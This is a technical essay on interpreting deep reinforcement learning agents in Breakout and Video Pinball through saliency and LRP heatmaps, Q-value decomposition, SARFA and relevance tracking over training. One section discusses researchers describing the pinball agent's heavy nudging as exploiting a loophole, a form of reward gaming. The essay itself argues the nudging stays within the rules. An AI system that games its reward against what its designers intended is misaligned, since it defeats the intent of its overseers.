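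One could separate those two explanations by putting a single brick back at the top of the tunnel while the ball is below the wall. The wall would look almost the same, but the ball could no longer get through. If the Q-value fell and the cloud faded, this would support the expected-score explanation. If only the Q-value fell, the cloud would probably be a response to the rest of the wall or to the location. If neither changed, the network might be unable to distinguish an open tunnel from a blocked one.

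Moving the tunnel to another column would test whether its location matters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) mirrored the wall for a different type of agent, and the saliency pattern did not move with the tunnel.

None of these tests would show that the agent aims at the tunnel, which requires seeing where it sends the ball. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) trained two agents with PPO, a method that adjusts an agent's move probabilities directly. They then gave the agents boards on which one column was empty except for a single brick, repeating this for every brick in the wall. An agent that knew how to exploit tunnels in general should have gone for that last brick wherever it was, but one agent favoured the right side of the screen and the other the central column, whatever the board looked like. The researchers rejected the idea that these agents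 had this general ability.

The result shows that an agent can be good at making one particular tunnel just because it habitually sends the ball to one place. A bright region there would look purposeful, and in a weak sense it would be, but the agent would not be choosing a tunnel because of where it leads. The result doesn't refute the interpretation of Lapuschkin and colleagues' agent, which was a DQN.

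### Tunnelling in an agent with two outputs

Greydanus and colleagues studied an actor-critic agent, in which the "actor" chooses moves and the "critic" estimates future score. They made separate heatmaps for the actor and the critic, a distinction missing from a DQN's heatmap. They then looked through videos of three games, with 2,000 frames from each.

They found that the agent entered what they called a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, although they had expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and stay that way. Once a site became salient, it remained so until the tunnel was finished. In their example, the critic's map was fairly inactive at first. Twenty frames later, it was bright at the far left of the wall and stayed bright for the next 70 frames.

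The word "mode" suggests that the agent entered a distinct internal state. Unlike a DQN, this agent had a memory, so it could have maintained such a state from one frame to the next. But the squared saliency score exaggerates moderate rises, and the maps alone don't show whether the agent remembered that it was digging a tunnel or just responded to the damaged wall in each frame.

The tunnel site was bright mainly in the critic's map. Greydanus and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved every ten million frames during training. Over time, the critic's saliency became concentrated in the upper left corner, and the actor's on the ball and paddle. The tunnel site therefore seems to have affected this agent's estimate of future score more than its choice of move, which depended mostly on the objects needed to keep the ball in play.

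This fits the expected-score explanation of the cloud, but the bright region that Greydanus and colleagues found was on the wall and lasted until the tunnel was finished, whereas the cloud was above the wall and was prominent afterwards. Blurring could hardly have detected a cloud over empty space anyway. A DQN also has no separate critic. Each of its Q-values combines how promising the game is overall with how good one move is, so the LRP map of a single Q-value can't show which of the two the cloud reflects.

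### A lost ball at step 764

Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that if the agent loses the ball after opening the tunnel, it may never serve the next one, even if it has balls left. This happens when the paddle is not roughly in the centre. They gave an example from a game without random moves.

Relevance on the paddle peaked around step 754, as the ball fell and the agent moved the paddle right to intercept it. The paddle missed, and relevance on it peaked again, at a lower level, around step 760 as the ball left the screen. After that, it was minimal. The network kept choosing "right", although the paddle was half hidden at the edge of the screen and could go no further. From step 764 on, the game was deadlocked. With no ball in play and the paddle not moving, the picture stayed the same, so the network kept receiving the same input, calculating the same four Q-values and choosing "right".

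It takes only a small error to cause this, as the Bellman equation shows. Let s be the frozen state, and suppose that the best action is to press fire and serve a new ball. Pressing right earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged, after which the best action is still to fire:

Q*(s, right) = 0 + γ · Q*(s, fire)

If γ is 0.99, the correct values of the two actions differ by only 1 percent. A network that overestimates "right" by slightly more than this will choose it, and will keep choosing it forever because nothing on the screen changes. More training on this state would tend to correct the error, but the agent rarely encounters a nearly empty board.

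Random moves also make the problem easy to miss. If 10 percent of actions are random and the four possible actions are equally likely, the agent presses fire by accident about once every 40 decisions. At four frames per decision, the average wait is less than three seconds. A random move to the left could also bring the paddle back into view and change the network's choice.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the deadlock to a lack of training on boards with few bricks left. They wrote that humans cope better with such rare situations because they understand the rules and can plan. They also described the deadlock as a failure to transfer knowledge, an ability they called a key element of true intelligence. The agent had learned early in training to press fire after losing a ball, but did not do so in this unfamiliar situation.

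Other agents have also had trouble with nearly empty boards, which supports the explanation about training. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied sometimes kept returning the ball along a fixed path that hit no bricks. When Foley and colleagues left only one brick on the board, their agents typically needed about 20 steps to hit it in some positions and 400 in others, with no obvious pattern. The fire button may be a separate difficulty. O'Reilly's *Fire on reset*, a passage from a programming book, notes that in Atari games the button often only starts play, and that agents sometimes struggle to learn this.

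The deadlock is good evidence that the agent doesn't understand Breakout. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent uses a tunnel strategy on the boards it knows well, because a player can have a reliable way of scoring and still be unable to continue when the game stops.

The low relevance on the paddle is harder to interpret. Lapuschkin and colleagues took it to mean that the model had lost track of the paddle. But they plotted the paddle's total relevance, and a half-hidden paddle has fewer pixels to receive any. They also report that whether the agent serves depends partly on whether the paddle is near the centre. The paddle's position therefore affects the choice of move even when the heatmap shows almost no relevance there. This is possible because the heatmap explains only the Q-value for "right". With no ball in play, the paddle may contribute very little to that value and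 still determine whether "right" or "fire" scores higher, since the two differ by only 1 percent.

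## Video Pinball: nudging the ball and ignoring the flippers

In the Video Pinball heatmaps, the two flippers at the bottom of the table stayed dark. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the agent ignored them and controlled the ball only by nudging the table. This argument rests mostly on a dark region of the heatmap, unlike the one for Breakout, which rested on a bright region.

### Four passes on the right, then a loop on the left

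Most of the action takes place around two rollovers, at the top right and top left of the table. At the start, the heatmap is bright on the ball and the right-hand rollover. The agent nudges the ball towards this rollover, helped by bounces off other parts of the table, and gets it through exactly four times. Each pass adds to the score and changes the icons at the bottom of the screen. Atari logos appear one at a time, and then the middle one turns into an X. The icons are also bright in the heatmap during this stage, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent was tracking its progress.

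After the fourth pass, the screen flashes white, the icons go dark in the heatmap, and the top-left rollover lights up. The agent nudges the ball across the table and then bounces it back and forth through this rollover, using a block below it. Each pass earns the same score as a pass on the right. The agent never nudges enough to cause a tilt.

Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the agent does this "indefinitely", but they also analysed a recording of about 95 seconds in which the loop broke down. The agent spent about 30 percent of the recording on the right-hand rollover and about half on the left-hand one. Then it made a mistake, the ball bounced away, and the agent had to get it back under control.

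The interpretation of the icons is fairly convincing. A DQN has no memory beyond its four input frames, so an agent that reliably leaves the right-hand rollover after the fourth pass must be responding to something visible, and the icons are the obvious candidate. A bug in the game could be used to check this. According to Atari Compendium's *VIDEO PINBALL / ARCADE PINBALL*, a list of the game's quirks, the ball occasionally goes through this rollover and scores without the icon appearing. An agent that relies on the icons should then go for a fifth pass.

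### When a dark object is an unused object

"Ignoring the flippers" can mean that the network's output doesn't depend on how the flippers look, or that the agent doesn't operate them. A heatmap is evidence about the first, but it doesn't follow that the agent doesn't operate the flippers. They stay in one place on the table, so the agent could operate them without relying on how they look.

The flippers could stay dark on a heatmap even if the agent used them constantly. A flipper at rest looks the same in every frame, so training can build its location into the network's weights. The Q-values of the flipper moves would then depend on the position of the ball. Breakout's paddle, by contrast, moves around, and the network can only get its position from the screen.

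Redundant cues can have the same effect. Just after a flipper hits the ball, the raised flipper and the ball's sudden upward movement carry much the same information. If the network relies on the ball's movement, the flipper may get little or no relevance.

The choice of frames also affects what the heatmaps can show. In Breakout, the paddle lights up only just before the ball reaches it. The corresponding moment in pinball is when the ball is falling towards the flippers, which rarely happens if the agent keeps the ball near the top of the table. Even if the flippers stay dark for a whole game, only a few of its frames may help show whether the agent attends to them.

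The heatmap method could also hide the flippers. Scaling each map by its brightest pixel would make flippers with some relevance look almost black next to a very bright rollover. The flippers would also stay dark if they only lowered the Q-value, because these LRP settings can't show negative contributions. Each map explains only the highest Q-value, so a map made when a nudge has the highest Q-value doesn't show what the Q-values of the flipper moves depend on.

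The X at the bottom of the screen may matter to the agent even though it is dark in the heatmap. It is the most obvious lasting sign that the agent has finished with the right-hand rollover, yet the icons lose their relevance when it appears. Perhaps the agent no longer needs the X, because the ball is soon on the left and the agent continues there. But the X might instead affect the agent's choice by lowering the value the network gives to moves back towards the right, which the heatmap would not show.

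Low relevance is better evidence that the network doesn't use an object if the same method has marked that object in other heatmaps. In the main article, Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the heatmaps lost track of the flippers after extensive training, which suggests that the flippers were brighter before. This supports their interpretation, because a method that could not mark flippers would have left them dark from the start. However, they gave no measurements for the flippers. The flippers might have faded only because the rollovers became brighter, or because the network had learned where the flippers were and no longer needed to detect them.

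A stronger case would use the undivided relevance values from frames where the ball is near the flippers, with separate maps for the Q-values of the flipper moves. If the flippers had almost no relevance even in those frames, it would be reasonable to conclude that their appearance made little difference to the network. This would not show whether the agent pressed them.

### Counting, disabling and hiding

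The simplest way to find out whether the agent uses the flippers is to count how often it moves them. According to Atari, pushing the joystick left, right or up without the red button moves the flippers, so flipper movements could be told apart from nudges in a log of the agent's actions.

The log should leave out random actions, because if one action in ten is random, the flippers will sometimes move even if the agent never chooses to move them. The agent may also choose a flipper command for some other effect. Atari Compendium reports that pushing right while the ball is in the left drain makes it bounce back up off an invisible ledge. If an agent learned this trick, the log would show it using the right flipper.

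Another check is to disable the flippers, so that the flipper commands do nothing, and compare scores over many games. If the scores stay the same, the agent doesn't need the flippers, even if it sometimes presses them. To test whether the agent needs to see the flippers, one can paint them black in the network's input but leave them working. An agent that used the flippers by watching only the ball would do worse with them disabled but might play just as well with them hidden.

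Lapuschkin and colleagues reported none of these checks. They did inspect the games in which the dark flippers occurred, and saw the agent move the ball to the rollover without using the flippers. This is direct evidence about the agent's behaviour, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but they didn't say how many games they inspected or how often the flippers moved. They tested a photo classifier more thoroughly in the same study, removing a source tag from horse pictures to confirm that the classifier relied on it.

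### What the map added to watching the game

As with the Breakout tunnel, Lapuschkin and colleagues argued that a heatmap of one game is enough to show that the agent ignores the flippers, and that this is not obvious just from watching it play.

The argument is weak here because a viewer can see whether a flipper moves, and a computer can count the commands from a single game. The researchers had already recorded every action over 2,000 frames of Breakout, so a similar log for Video Pinball would have taken little extra work. One game is also a small sample for either method, since a heatmap covers only the situations that occur in that game.

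The heatmap was still useful because it prompted a closer look. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' account, they noticed the dark flippers first and inspected the play afterwards. Someone watching a fast game might follow the ball and overlook the flippers. The heatmap also showed that the agent's output seemed to depend on the small icons at the bottom of the screen, which would be hard to notice from the play alone. A viewer could count the four passes but would have to guess which part of the screen the agent used to track them.

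### A multiplier or an extra ball

Lapuschkin and colleagues gave two different accounts of what the agent gains from the four passes. In the main article and the *Description of Supplementary Files* for their video, they wrote that the passes activate a multiplier. In the supplement, they wrote that the fourth pass earns an extra ball, after which the player can't earn another until losing a ball.

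In Atari's rules, as in the supplement, the X stands for an extra ball. The closest thing to a multiplier is the left-hand rollover, on the other side of the table. Each pass through it raises a counter that increases the bonus the player receives on losing the ball. The main article may have confused the X with this rollover.

The same bright patches have been explained in two ways, and the heatmap would look the same under either explanation. At most, it shows that the network's output depended on the right-hand rollover and the icons. The researchers had to rely on their knowledge of the game to explain the rollover's purpose.

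The difference matters because a multiplier would start adding points with the next hit, whereas an extra ball helps only after the player loses the current one. In the supplement, the researchers described the agent as first securing an extra ball to prolong the game and then switching sides to build up the bonus in case it lost the ball. They called this "highly strategic behavior" aimed at long-term reward. This description makes sense only if the four passes earn an extra ball, since a multiplier would just increase the points the agent was about to score.

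The training procedure casts doubt on both explanations. The researchers based their program on the original DQN design, which clipped rewards. If they kept the clipping, a multiplier would not have increased the agent's reward, because a hit worth ten times as many points would still have counted as +1.

An extra ball has some value under clipping, because it allows more hits, but discounting makes that value very small if the current ball lasts a long time. In the 95-second recording, the agent spent several hundred decisions on the left-hand rollover alone. If γ is 0.99, a point 500 decisions away is worth only 0.7 percent of a point now. The bonus is discounted in the same way, because it also arrives when the player loses the ball. For an agent this good at keeping the ball in play, neither reward would have had much influence on the Q-values. The extra ball would have mattered more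 early in training, when the agent lost balls quickly, and the network may have kept a preference it learned then.

Short-term reward is a simpler explanation for most of the sequence, because every pass through either rollover scores immediately. It doesn't explain why the agent switches sides after exactly four passes. One could test whether the X icon controls the switch by showing it to the agent at the start of a ball and seeing whether the agent skips the right-hand rollover. Even if it did, this wouldn't show that the agent valued the extra ball.

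### Playing by the rules, and cheating

In the main article, Lapuschkin and colleagues cited Video Pinball as an example of "what humans would consider as cheating". They wrote that the agent had learned to abuse the tilt threshold. A high score alone would not have revealed this. The same behaviour might fail on a real pinball table, where a few strong shoves would cause a tilt, or in an updated version of the video game that prevented excessive nudging.

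In the supplement, Lapuschkin and colleagues added that people who play together usually have an unspoken agreement about what is fair, and may exclude anyone who breaks it. The agent faces no such social pressure unless its developers build it into the game or the reward. They also conceded that the agent plays by the rules, that nudging is a clever way to maximise its reward, and that such behaviour is "certainly fine" in Atari games.

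The paper's supplement discusses both the tunnel in Breakout and the nudging in Video Pinball as possible cheating, but the main article presents the tunnel as strategic behaviour and the nudging as exploiting a loophole. The heatmaps don't explain this difference, since in both games the agent gets the ball to a place where it can score repeatedly with little risk. Tunneling seems more respectable because people already regard it as good play.

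People seem to regard nudging in Video Pinball the same way, judging by a few reviews. Indie Gamer Chick's *Video Pinball, Bumper Bash, and Midnight Magic (Atari 2600) Reviews* describes the nudge as the only real way to play the game. A reviewer at HonestGamers recommends nudging to collect extra lives and bonus points in the chutes, which is very close to what the agent does. Retroist's *Video Pinball for Atari 2600* praises the game because players who know the table well can repeatedly nudge the ball into the same features. Three reviews can't settle what most people think, but they are evidence against the claim that people would object.

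Atari wrote that the game "requires skillful control of the flippers". Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that an agent that manages without them plays in a way the designers may not have expected. This is different from cheating, since players often find such methods without breaking a rule.

The point about real pinball tables is sound, but nobody trained the agent to play on them. The comparison with the horse pictures is also misleading. A source tag only happens to accompany horses, so a classifier that relies on it will fail when the tag is missing. Nudging the ball causes it to score in Video Pinball, which is what the researchers trained the agent to do. If they had wanted it to use the flippers, they could have subtracted points for every nudge.

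## Expected score or choice of move

The heatmaps of Breakout and Video Pinball all divide up the Q-value of the agent's preferred move, but that value usually depends mostly on things that have little to do with the next move. When the ball is bouncing above the bricks, the agent will score many points whether the paddle goes left or right. A map of the Q-value marks whatever the network uses to predict those points, so it may tell us very little about why the agent went left.

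### State value and advantage

A standard definition splits the Q-value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

The state value, V(s), is the score the agent can expect from state s if it plays as usual. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much taking action a now would raise or lower that expected score. Since V(s) is the same for every action, only the advantages affect the choice. Adding 5 to all four Q-values in a Breakout frame would give LRP 5 more units of relevance to distribute, but the agent would make the same move.

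For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value. The preferred action then has an advantage of zero, and the others have advantages of zero or less. Lapuschkin and colleagues started LRP from the highest Q-value, so by this definition their heatmaps represent only the state value.

Suppose "left" has a Q-value of 10.0 and "right" has 9.8, and ignore the other two actions. The broken wall adds 9.3 to both values, the ball adds 0.5 to both, and the position of the paddle adds 0.2 to "left" only. A heatmap for "left" divides the full 10.0 among these features, so the wall gets 93 percent of the relevance, the ball 5 percent and the paddle 2 percent, although only the paddle's position makes "left" score higher than "right". The paddle may look brighter than 2 percent suggests because it has fewer pixels than the wall, but it could easily be almost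 invisible.

The paddle could also be completely dark in a heatmap of the Q-value for "left". If the paddle's position added nothing to that Q-value and instead took 0.2 off the Q-value for "right", the agent would still choose "left" because of the paddle's position, but the heatmap would not show it.

Real gaps can be much smaller than 2 percent. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for an improved DQN playing Seaquest, the best action's Q-value was on average about 0.04 higher than the second best, while the average state value was about 15. The agent's choice between its top two actions therefore depended on roughly 0.3 percent of the value that a heatmap would divide among the pixels. The paper warns that with gaps this small, a little noise in the training updates can reorder the actions and abruptly change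 the agent's behaviour.

### How far apart the Q-values are

Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the spread of the Q-values in Breakout:

Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

Here q_max and q_min are the highest and lowest Q-values in a frame. Δq was calculated over a sequence of 500 frames for the same network after 2, 20 and 200 training epochs of 100,000 updates each. After 2 epochs, Δq fluctuated strongly with no clear pattern. After 20, distinct peaks had appeared. After 200, Δq was close to zero except when a falling ball was low enough that the agent had to act. These peaks were small while the ball was slow and grew once it sped up, since the agent then had less time to recover from a wrong move.

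The paddle lights up in the heatmaps at about the same moments, when the agent can no longer undo a wrong move.

The researchers took the peaks to mean that one action dominated the others, but the formula compares only the best and worst actions, so it doesn't quite show this. Q-values of 10, 9.9, 9.9 and 7 have a spread of 30 percent, even though three of the actions are nearly tied. A large spread means that at least one action is much worse than the best. A spread near zero is easier to interpret because it means all the actions are nearly tied.

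### Does the cloud guide any move?

The relevance cloud above the bricks remains when the ball is below the wall, where it is far from the paddle much of the time. If the spread is close to zero in those frames, nearly all the score that the heatmap divides up is score the network predicts whatever the agent does next. The cloud could therefore reflect predicted points without guiding any action. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not draw this inference, which rests on the measured spread and the way the maps were made.

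A small spread in Q-values (Δq) doesn't prove that the area above the bricks has no effect on the agent's choice of move. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value however narrow its lead, and that area might account for the lead. The most informative frames are those in which the ball is about to hit the paddle, because a Breakout player aims by choosing which part of the paddle the ball hits. An agent that sends the ball to the tunnel on purpose has to do it then. Δq is large in these frames, but this may be mostly because missing the ball is so much worse than returning it. The difference in Q-value between returning the ball towards the tunnel and returning it towards intact bricks could be far smaller, and Δq doesn't isolate it.

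A defender of the original interpretation could reply that valuing a region is part of how a Q-learner pursues it. During training, the high value of having the ball above the wall raises the Q-value of the move that sent it there, until the agent prefers that move. Wang and colleagues write that the choice of action matters only in some states, but that algorithms that learn from their own estimates need good state values in every state.

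A map of expected score can also match the right choice of move. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) divides an agent's expected return among features using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. In one of its examples, a dice game, each die is a feature, and a die gets a negative Shapley value if and only if the best policy is to roll it again.

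The reply is right about training, which makes the cloud relevant, since a preference for the tunnel would have to develop from a valuation like this. But a network that learned only to predict the scores of someone else's games would also value an open route to the space above the wall, even though it would have no moves to choose. The dice game is also a favourable case because the player can change each die directly, whereas a Breakout agent can value the space above the bricks without having learned which paddle movement sends the ball there.

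### Separate maps for the value and the move

Wang and colleagues built a network that makes the split itself. Their dueling network has the convolutional layers of an ordinary DQN, followed by two separate streams of fully connected layers. One stream outputs a state value, and the other outputs an advantage for each action. The network then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′)

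Without the subtraction, the split between V and the advantages would be arbitrary, because adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every advantage changes no Q-value. Subtracting the highest advantage would make V equal the highest Q-value, which matches the definition of V for an agent that always takes the best action. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average advantage because it made training more stable, so their value stream estimates the average of the Q-values.

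"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows gradient maps for two moments in Enduro, a racing game. It maps the network's value stream, which estimates the expected score, and its advantage stream, which compares the possible moves. With no cars in front, the value map marked the on-screen score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly blank, since steering hardly mattered. When a car was immediately ahead, the advantage map marked it. Two frames are only an illustration, but they fit the pattern in Breakout, where the choice of move matters briefly and the expected score matters all the time.

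The separation may not be perfect. The network subtracts the average only after the advantage stream has produced its output, so a map of that raw output could include something that raises every advantage equally and then cancels out. Wang and colleagues showed no such maps for Breakout, although their network played it nearly as well as the 2015 DQN, scoring 345 points to its 386. Value and advantage maps of a dueling network could show whether a cloud appears in only one of them, but that network would still differ from the one Lapuschkin and colleagues studied.

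The actor and critic outputs of an actor-critic agent can also be mapped separately. Greydanus and colleagues found that the two maps generally highlighted very different regions, although both outputs came from the same network. In Breakout, the tunnel site was bright mainly in the critic's map, while the actor's map mainly highlighted the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a particular alien while the agent was aiming. When the agent fired, the critic's map highlighted the target, which the researchers took as anticipation of the reward. A map of one Q-value would have mixed these two responses.

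Even the actor's map can give a patch of screen high saliency when blurring that patch makes no move more or less likely. This can happen because Greydanus and colleagues measured changes in the numbers from which the agent calculates its move probabilities, and adding the same amount to all these numbers leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A comparison by Beylier and colleagues suggests a feature that predicts the score may also affect the choice of move. In Breakout, about 60 percent of the relevance in their profiles of trained DQNs was on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQNs' scores collapsed, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. If the DQNs had used the bricks only to predict points, adding the same amount to every Q-value, the new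 colour should not have changed the ranking of the moves. However, the colour may have disturbed hidden neurons that the network also needs for tracking the ball.

The critics in A2C and PPO also predict the score, so score prediction alone doesn't explain why brick relevance differs between these agents and DQNs. DQNs with much smaller replay memories had only about 25 percent of their relevance on the bricks. Beylier and colleagues made the A2C and PPO maps from a layer that the actor and critic share, so those maps don't separate expected score from choice of move.

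### SARFA: scoring effects on one move

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a perturbation method for explaining a particular action. They objected that existing methods highlighted anything that changed the agent's estimates, even if it was unrelated to the move. In one of their chess positions, White's best move is bishop to b6, which traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the earlier methods marked it as important.

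SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. For the chosen action â, the share is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The method then removes a chess piece, or blurs a patch of an Atari screen, to get a changed state s′. The fall in the share is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If the change lowers every Q-value by the same amount, Δp is zero. The method also calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how much these differ between s and s′ using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. It turns D into a similarity score K and combines this with Δp:

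K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either of them is low. A feature therefore scores highly only if removing it lowers the chosen action's value relative to the other actions and barely changes how those other actions compare with each other.

In the Breakout example with Q-values of 10.0 and 9.8, the share of "left" is about 0.55. If blurring the wall lowers both Q-values by 3, the share stays the same and the wall scores zero. If blurring the paddle lowers only the Q-value of "left", by 0.2, the share falls to 0.50. K is 1 because there is only one other action, so the paddle scores about 0.095. A method that measured only the fall in the Q-value of "left" would score the wall at 3 and the paddle at 0.2.

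Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who each tried to solve 15 puzzles. The players solved 57 percent without a map and 72 percent with SARFA. With maps based on the formulas of Greydanus and colleagues, they solved only 41 percent, apparently because these maps highlighted pieces unrelated to the solution. They did worst, at 25 percent, with a method from Iyer and colleagues that measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value. Puri and colleagues wrote that this last kind of map was marginally better than none, which contradicts their figures.

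In a separate test, three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores matched their judgements with an AUC of 0.92, where 1 means that every important piece scores above every unimportant one and 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the maps are useful to chess players, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a program may choose the right move because of pieces that an expert wouldn't mark.

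Requiring the other moves to keep the same values relative to one another can also leave out part of the explanation. In the same bishop position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues treated the pawn as irrelevant because it doesn't affect the value of the move to b6. But the pawn helps explain why the program preferred that move to the other one.

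For Breakout, Puri and colleagues showed example maps but no measurements. The maps were more focused than those of Greydanus and colleagues, whose actor-critic agents they used, but a focused map isn't necessarily correct. Puri and colleagues also acknowledged that SARFA cannot show the importance of an empty space, because it only removes information. It therefore doesn't help with the cloud, most of which lies over empty black screen. They suggested adding pieces to empty squares in future work, and the Breakout equivalent would be adding bricks above the wall.

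### Why this move and not that one

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, draws on research in cognitive science and social psychology which found that good explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened and not another. Beylier and colleagues note that explanations of networks that output a quantity similarly need a reference value. In a muscle-control task, they used zero, which meant leaving the muscle as it was. For a Q-value in Breakout, zero would mean that no more points are coming, so a map that divides up the whole Q-value explains why the agent expects any points at all. The Q-value of "right" is the natural reference for explaining why the agent goes left and not right.

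LRP could do this with a small change, although Lapuschkin and colleagues did not try it. The last layer of their network has no ReLU, so each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activities in the layer below, plus a bias. The difference between two Q-values is a weighted sum as well:

Q(s, left) − Q(s, right) = Σ x_i · (w_i,left − w_i,right) + b_left − b_right

Here x_i is the activity of neuron i in the last hidden layer, the w's are its weights to the two outputs, and the b's are the biases. One can treat this difference as the output of a single neuron and start LRP there. In the example, LRP would then distribute only 0.2, and if the contributions of the wall and the ball cancelled exactly, all of it would go to the paddle.

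The last layer should use the simple proportional rule, because setting β to zero there would hide everything that favours "right". Biases aside, this gives the same result as making a map for each action with the same rule in the last layer and subtracting one from the other. The maps have to be subtracted before scaling, since dividing each by its brightest pixel would make the subtraction meaningless. The difference between the Q-values, 10.0 and 9.8, is small compared with the values themselves, so minor errors in how LRP divides them up could easily be larger than the difference.

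One could apply this to the cloud by taking the frames in which the ball is about to reach the paddle, making difference maps for the available moves, and adding up the relevance above the wall. If the cloud vanished, this would support the view that it reflects expected score and does not guide the move. If it remained, the area above the wall would seem to affect the choice, though the w-squared rule could still be spreading relevance from nearby bricks onto the empty space.

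Another approach is to look for a slightly different state in which the agent would choose another action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reviews such counterfactual methods and reports that they have improved people's understanding of agents in controlled studies. Researchers have applied them only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. In Breakout, a counterfactual frame that differed only in the tunnel would be much better evidence that the tunnel guides the agent's moves than a bright patch in a saliency map of one Q-value.

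Maps of whole Q-values remain in use. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that computes the gradient of the Q-value, keeps the pixels where the gradient is largest and masks the rest. This helps the network learn which parts of the image matter for the task. The map includes everything that affects the expected score, which is not a drawback here because nobody is using it to explain a particular move.

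## Counting relevance on each object during training

A single heatmap cannot show how relevance changes during training, so Lapuschkin and colleagues measured this change for Breakout. They marked out the ball, the paddle and the tunnel in each frame, added up the heatmap relevance on each, and tracked the totals through training. In the main article, they wrote that this measurable progress "clearly indicates the unfolding of strategic behavior".

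### Relative relevance

A plain total would be misleading for two reasons. A large object collects more relevance than a small one just by covering more pixels, and a well-trained network predicts higher Q-values, which gives LRP more relevance to distribute. Relative relevance corrects for both:

r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object that covers 0.5 percent of the frame and receives 5 percent of the relevance has a relative relevance r of 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, so its pixels receive on average ten times as much relevance as the average pixel in the frame. If LRP spread the relevance evenly over the screen, every object would have an r of 1. If the Q-value and every pixel's relevance doubled, r would stay the same.

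This measure favours small objects. Suppose the ball covers 0.1 percent of the frame and gets 5 percent of the relevance, while the wall covers 15 percent and gets 60 percent. The ball then scores 50 and the wall only 4, although the wall accounts for twelve times as much of the Q-value. So the ball's curve can run far above the tunnel's without the ball contributing more to the estimate. A curve can also fall while the relevance on its object stays the same, if relevance elsewhere in the frame increases.

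The scores also depend on where Lapuschkin and colleagues drew the boundaries. They put a box around the ball and another around the paddle, each with two pixels of padding on every side. For a ball 2 pixels wide and 4 high, the box would be 6 by 8 pixels, or six times the ball's area. The padding captures the halo that LRP produces around small objects, but it lowers the score if the relevance is exactly on the ball. They counted relevance on the ball only when it was below the bricks, and on the paddle only when the two boxes didn't overlap. The second rule leaves out some frames in which the ball is about to touch the paddle, which is when the paddle lights up in the heatmap, so the paddle's curve may be too low.

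They described no such rule for the tunnel. When the ball flies through it, the ball's relevance presumably counts as the tunnel's.

### Six training runs of Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks for 200 epochs each and saved a snapshot after every epoch, for a total of 1,200 snapshots at different levels of skill. They let a fully trained network play for 2,000 frames, took 500 frames from early in the game and 500 from late, and ran every snapshot on those same frames. They computed each heatmap for the action that the snapshot itself rated highest.

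The ball's relative relevance rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle's rose a few epochs later. The networks began to focus on the tunnel after about 50 epochs, and its relevance rose until about epoch 80 and then stayed almost level. According to the researchers, the networks had started trying to build tunnels at the sides of the wall earlier, after roughly 40 epochs.

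They explained the order by how long each object takes to affect the score. A network can predict an imminent point or lost ball from the ball's position and direction, so it can learn to use them without knowing much about later frames. The paddle matters because it keeps the ball in play for later points. The Bellman equation gives the same order, since value spreads backwards from the moment of scoring, and a tunnel adds most to the score after the ball has gone through it. But any network that gradually gets better at predicting the score would be expected to show this order, whether or not it is learning a strategy.

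The researchers took the early rise of the ball's curve to mean that the convolutional filters had already learned to respond to moving objects, while the later layers could not yet turn this into good moves. They thought such curves could help developers work out whether an agent that plays badly is failing to track objects or failing to choose good moves. This is reasonable, although relevance on the ball only means that the ball contributed to the predicted score, and a wrong prediction can depend on the ball as much as a right one.

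### Other networks and other memory sizes

The six runs used the network design of 2015 and a replay memory of a million steps. Lapuschkin and colleagues also varied the network and the memory, and the curves changed as follows:

| Variant | Effect on the curves |
|---|---|
| 2013 network, with one convolutional layer fewer | Ball and paddle rise about 5 epochs later; tunnel rises in two stages and ends higher |
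| Small network, with one fully connected layer instead of two | Ball and paddle rise very early; tunnel stays low |
| Memory of 50,000 steps | Tunnel rises earlier and more gradually, and ends lower |
| Memory of 5 million steps | Tunnel rises later and more abruptly, and ends higher |

The small network is the most informative of these because it works as a control. The researchers gave it frames with open tunnels and applied the same LRP method, but the tunnel got little relevance. So an open tunnel in a frame is not enough to produce a high score, even with an input rule that can give relevance to black pixels. The other networks' higher scores must come from something in their weights.

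The reason for the small network's failure is less clear. The researchers attributed it to the network's limited capacity for making decisions, but the network also returned only three balls out of four. At that rate an agent makes three returns on average before it misses, or about 15 in a game with five balls. Each return removes at most one brick while the ball stays below the wall. Removing 15 bricks from different parts of a wall six rows deep would hardly ever open a column, so the small network may have had almost no experience of tunnels to learn from.

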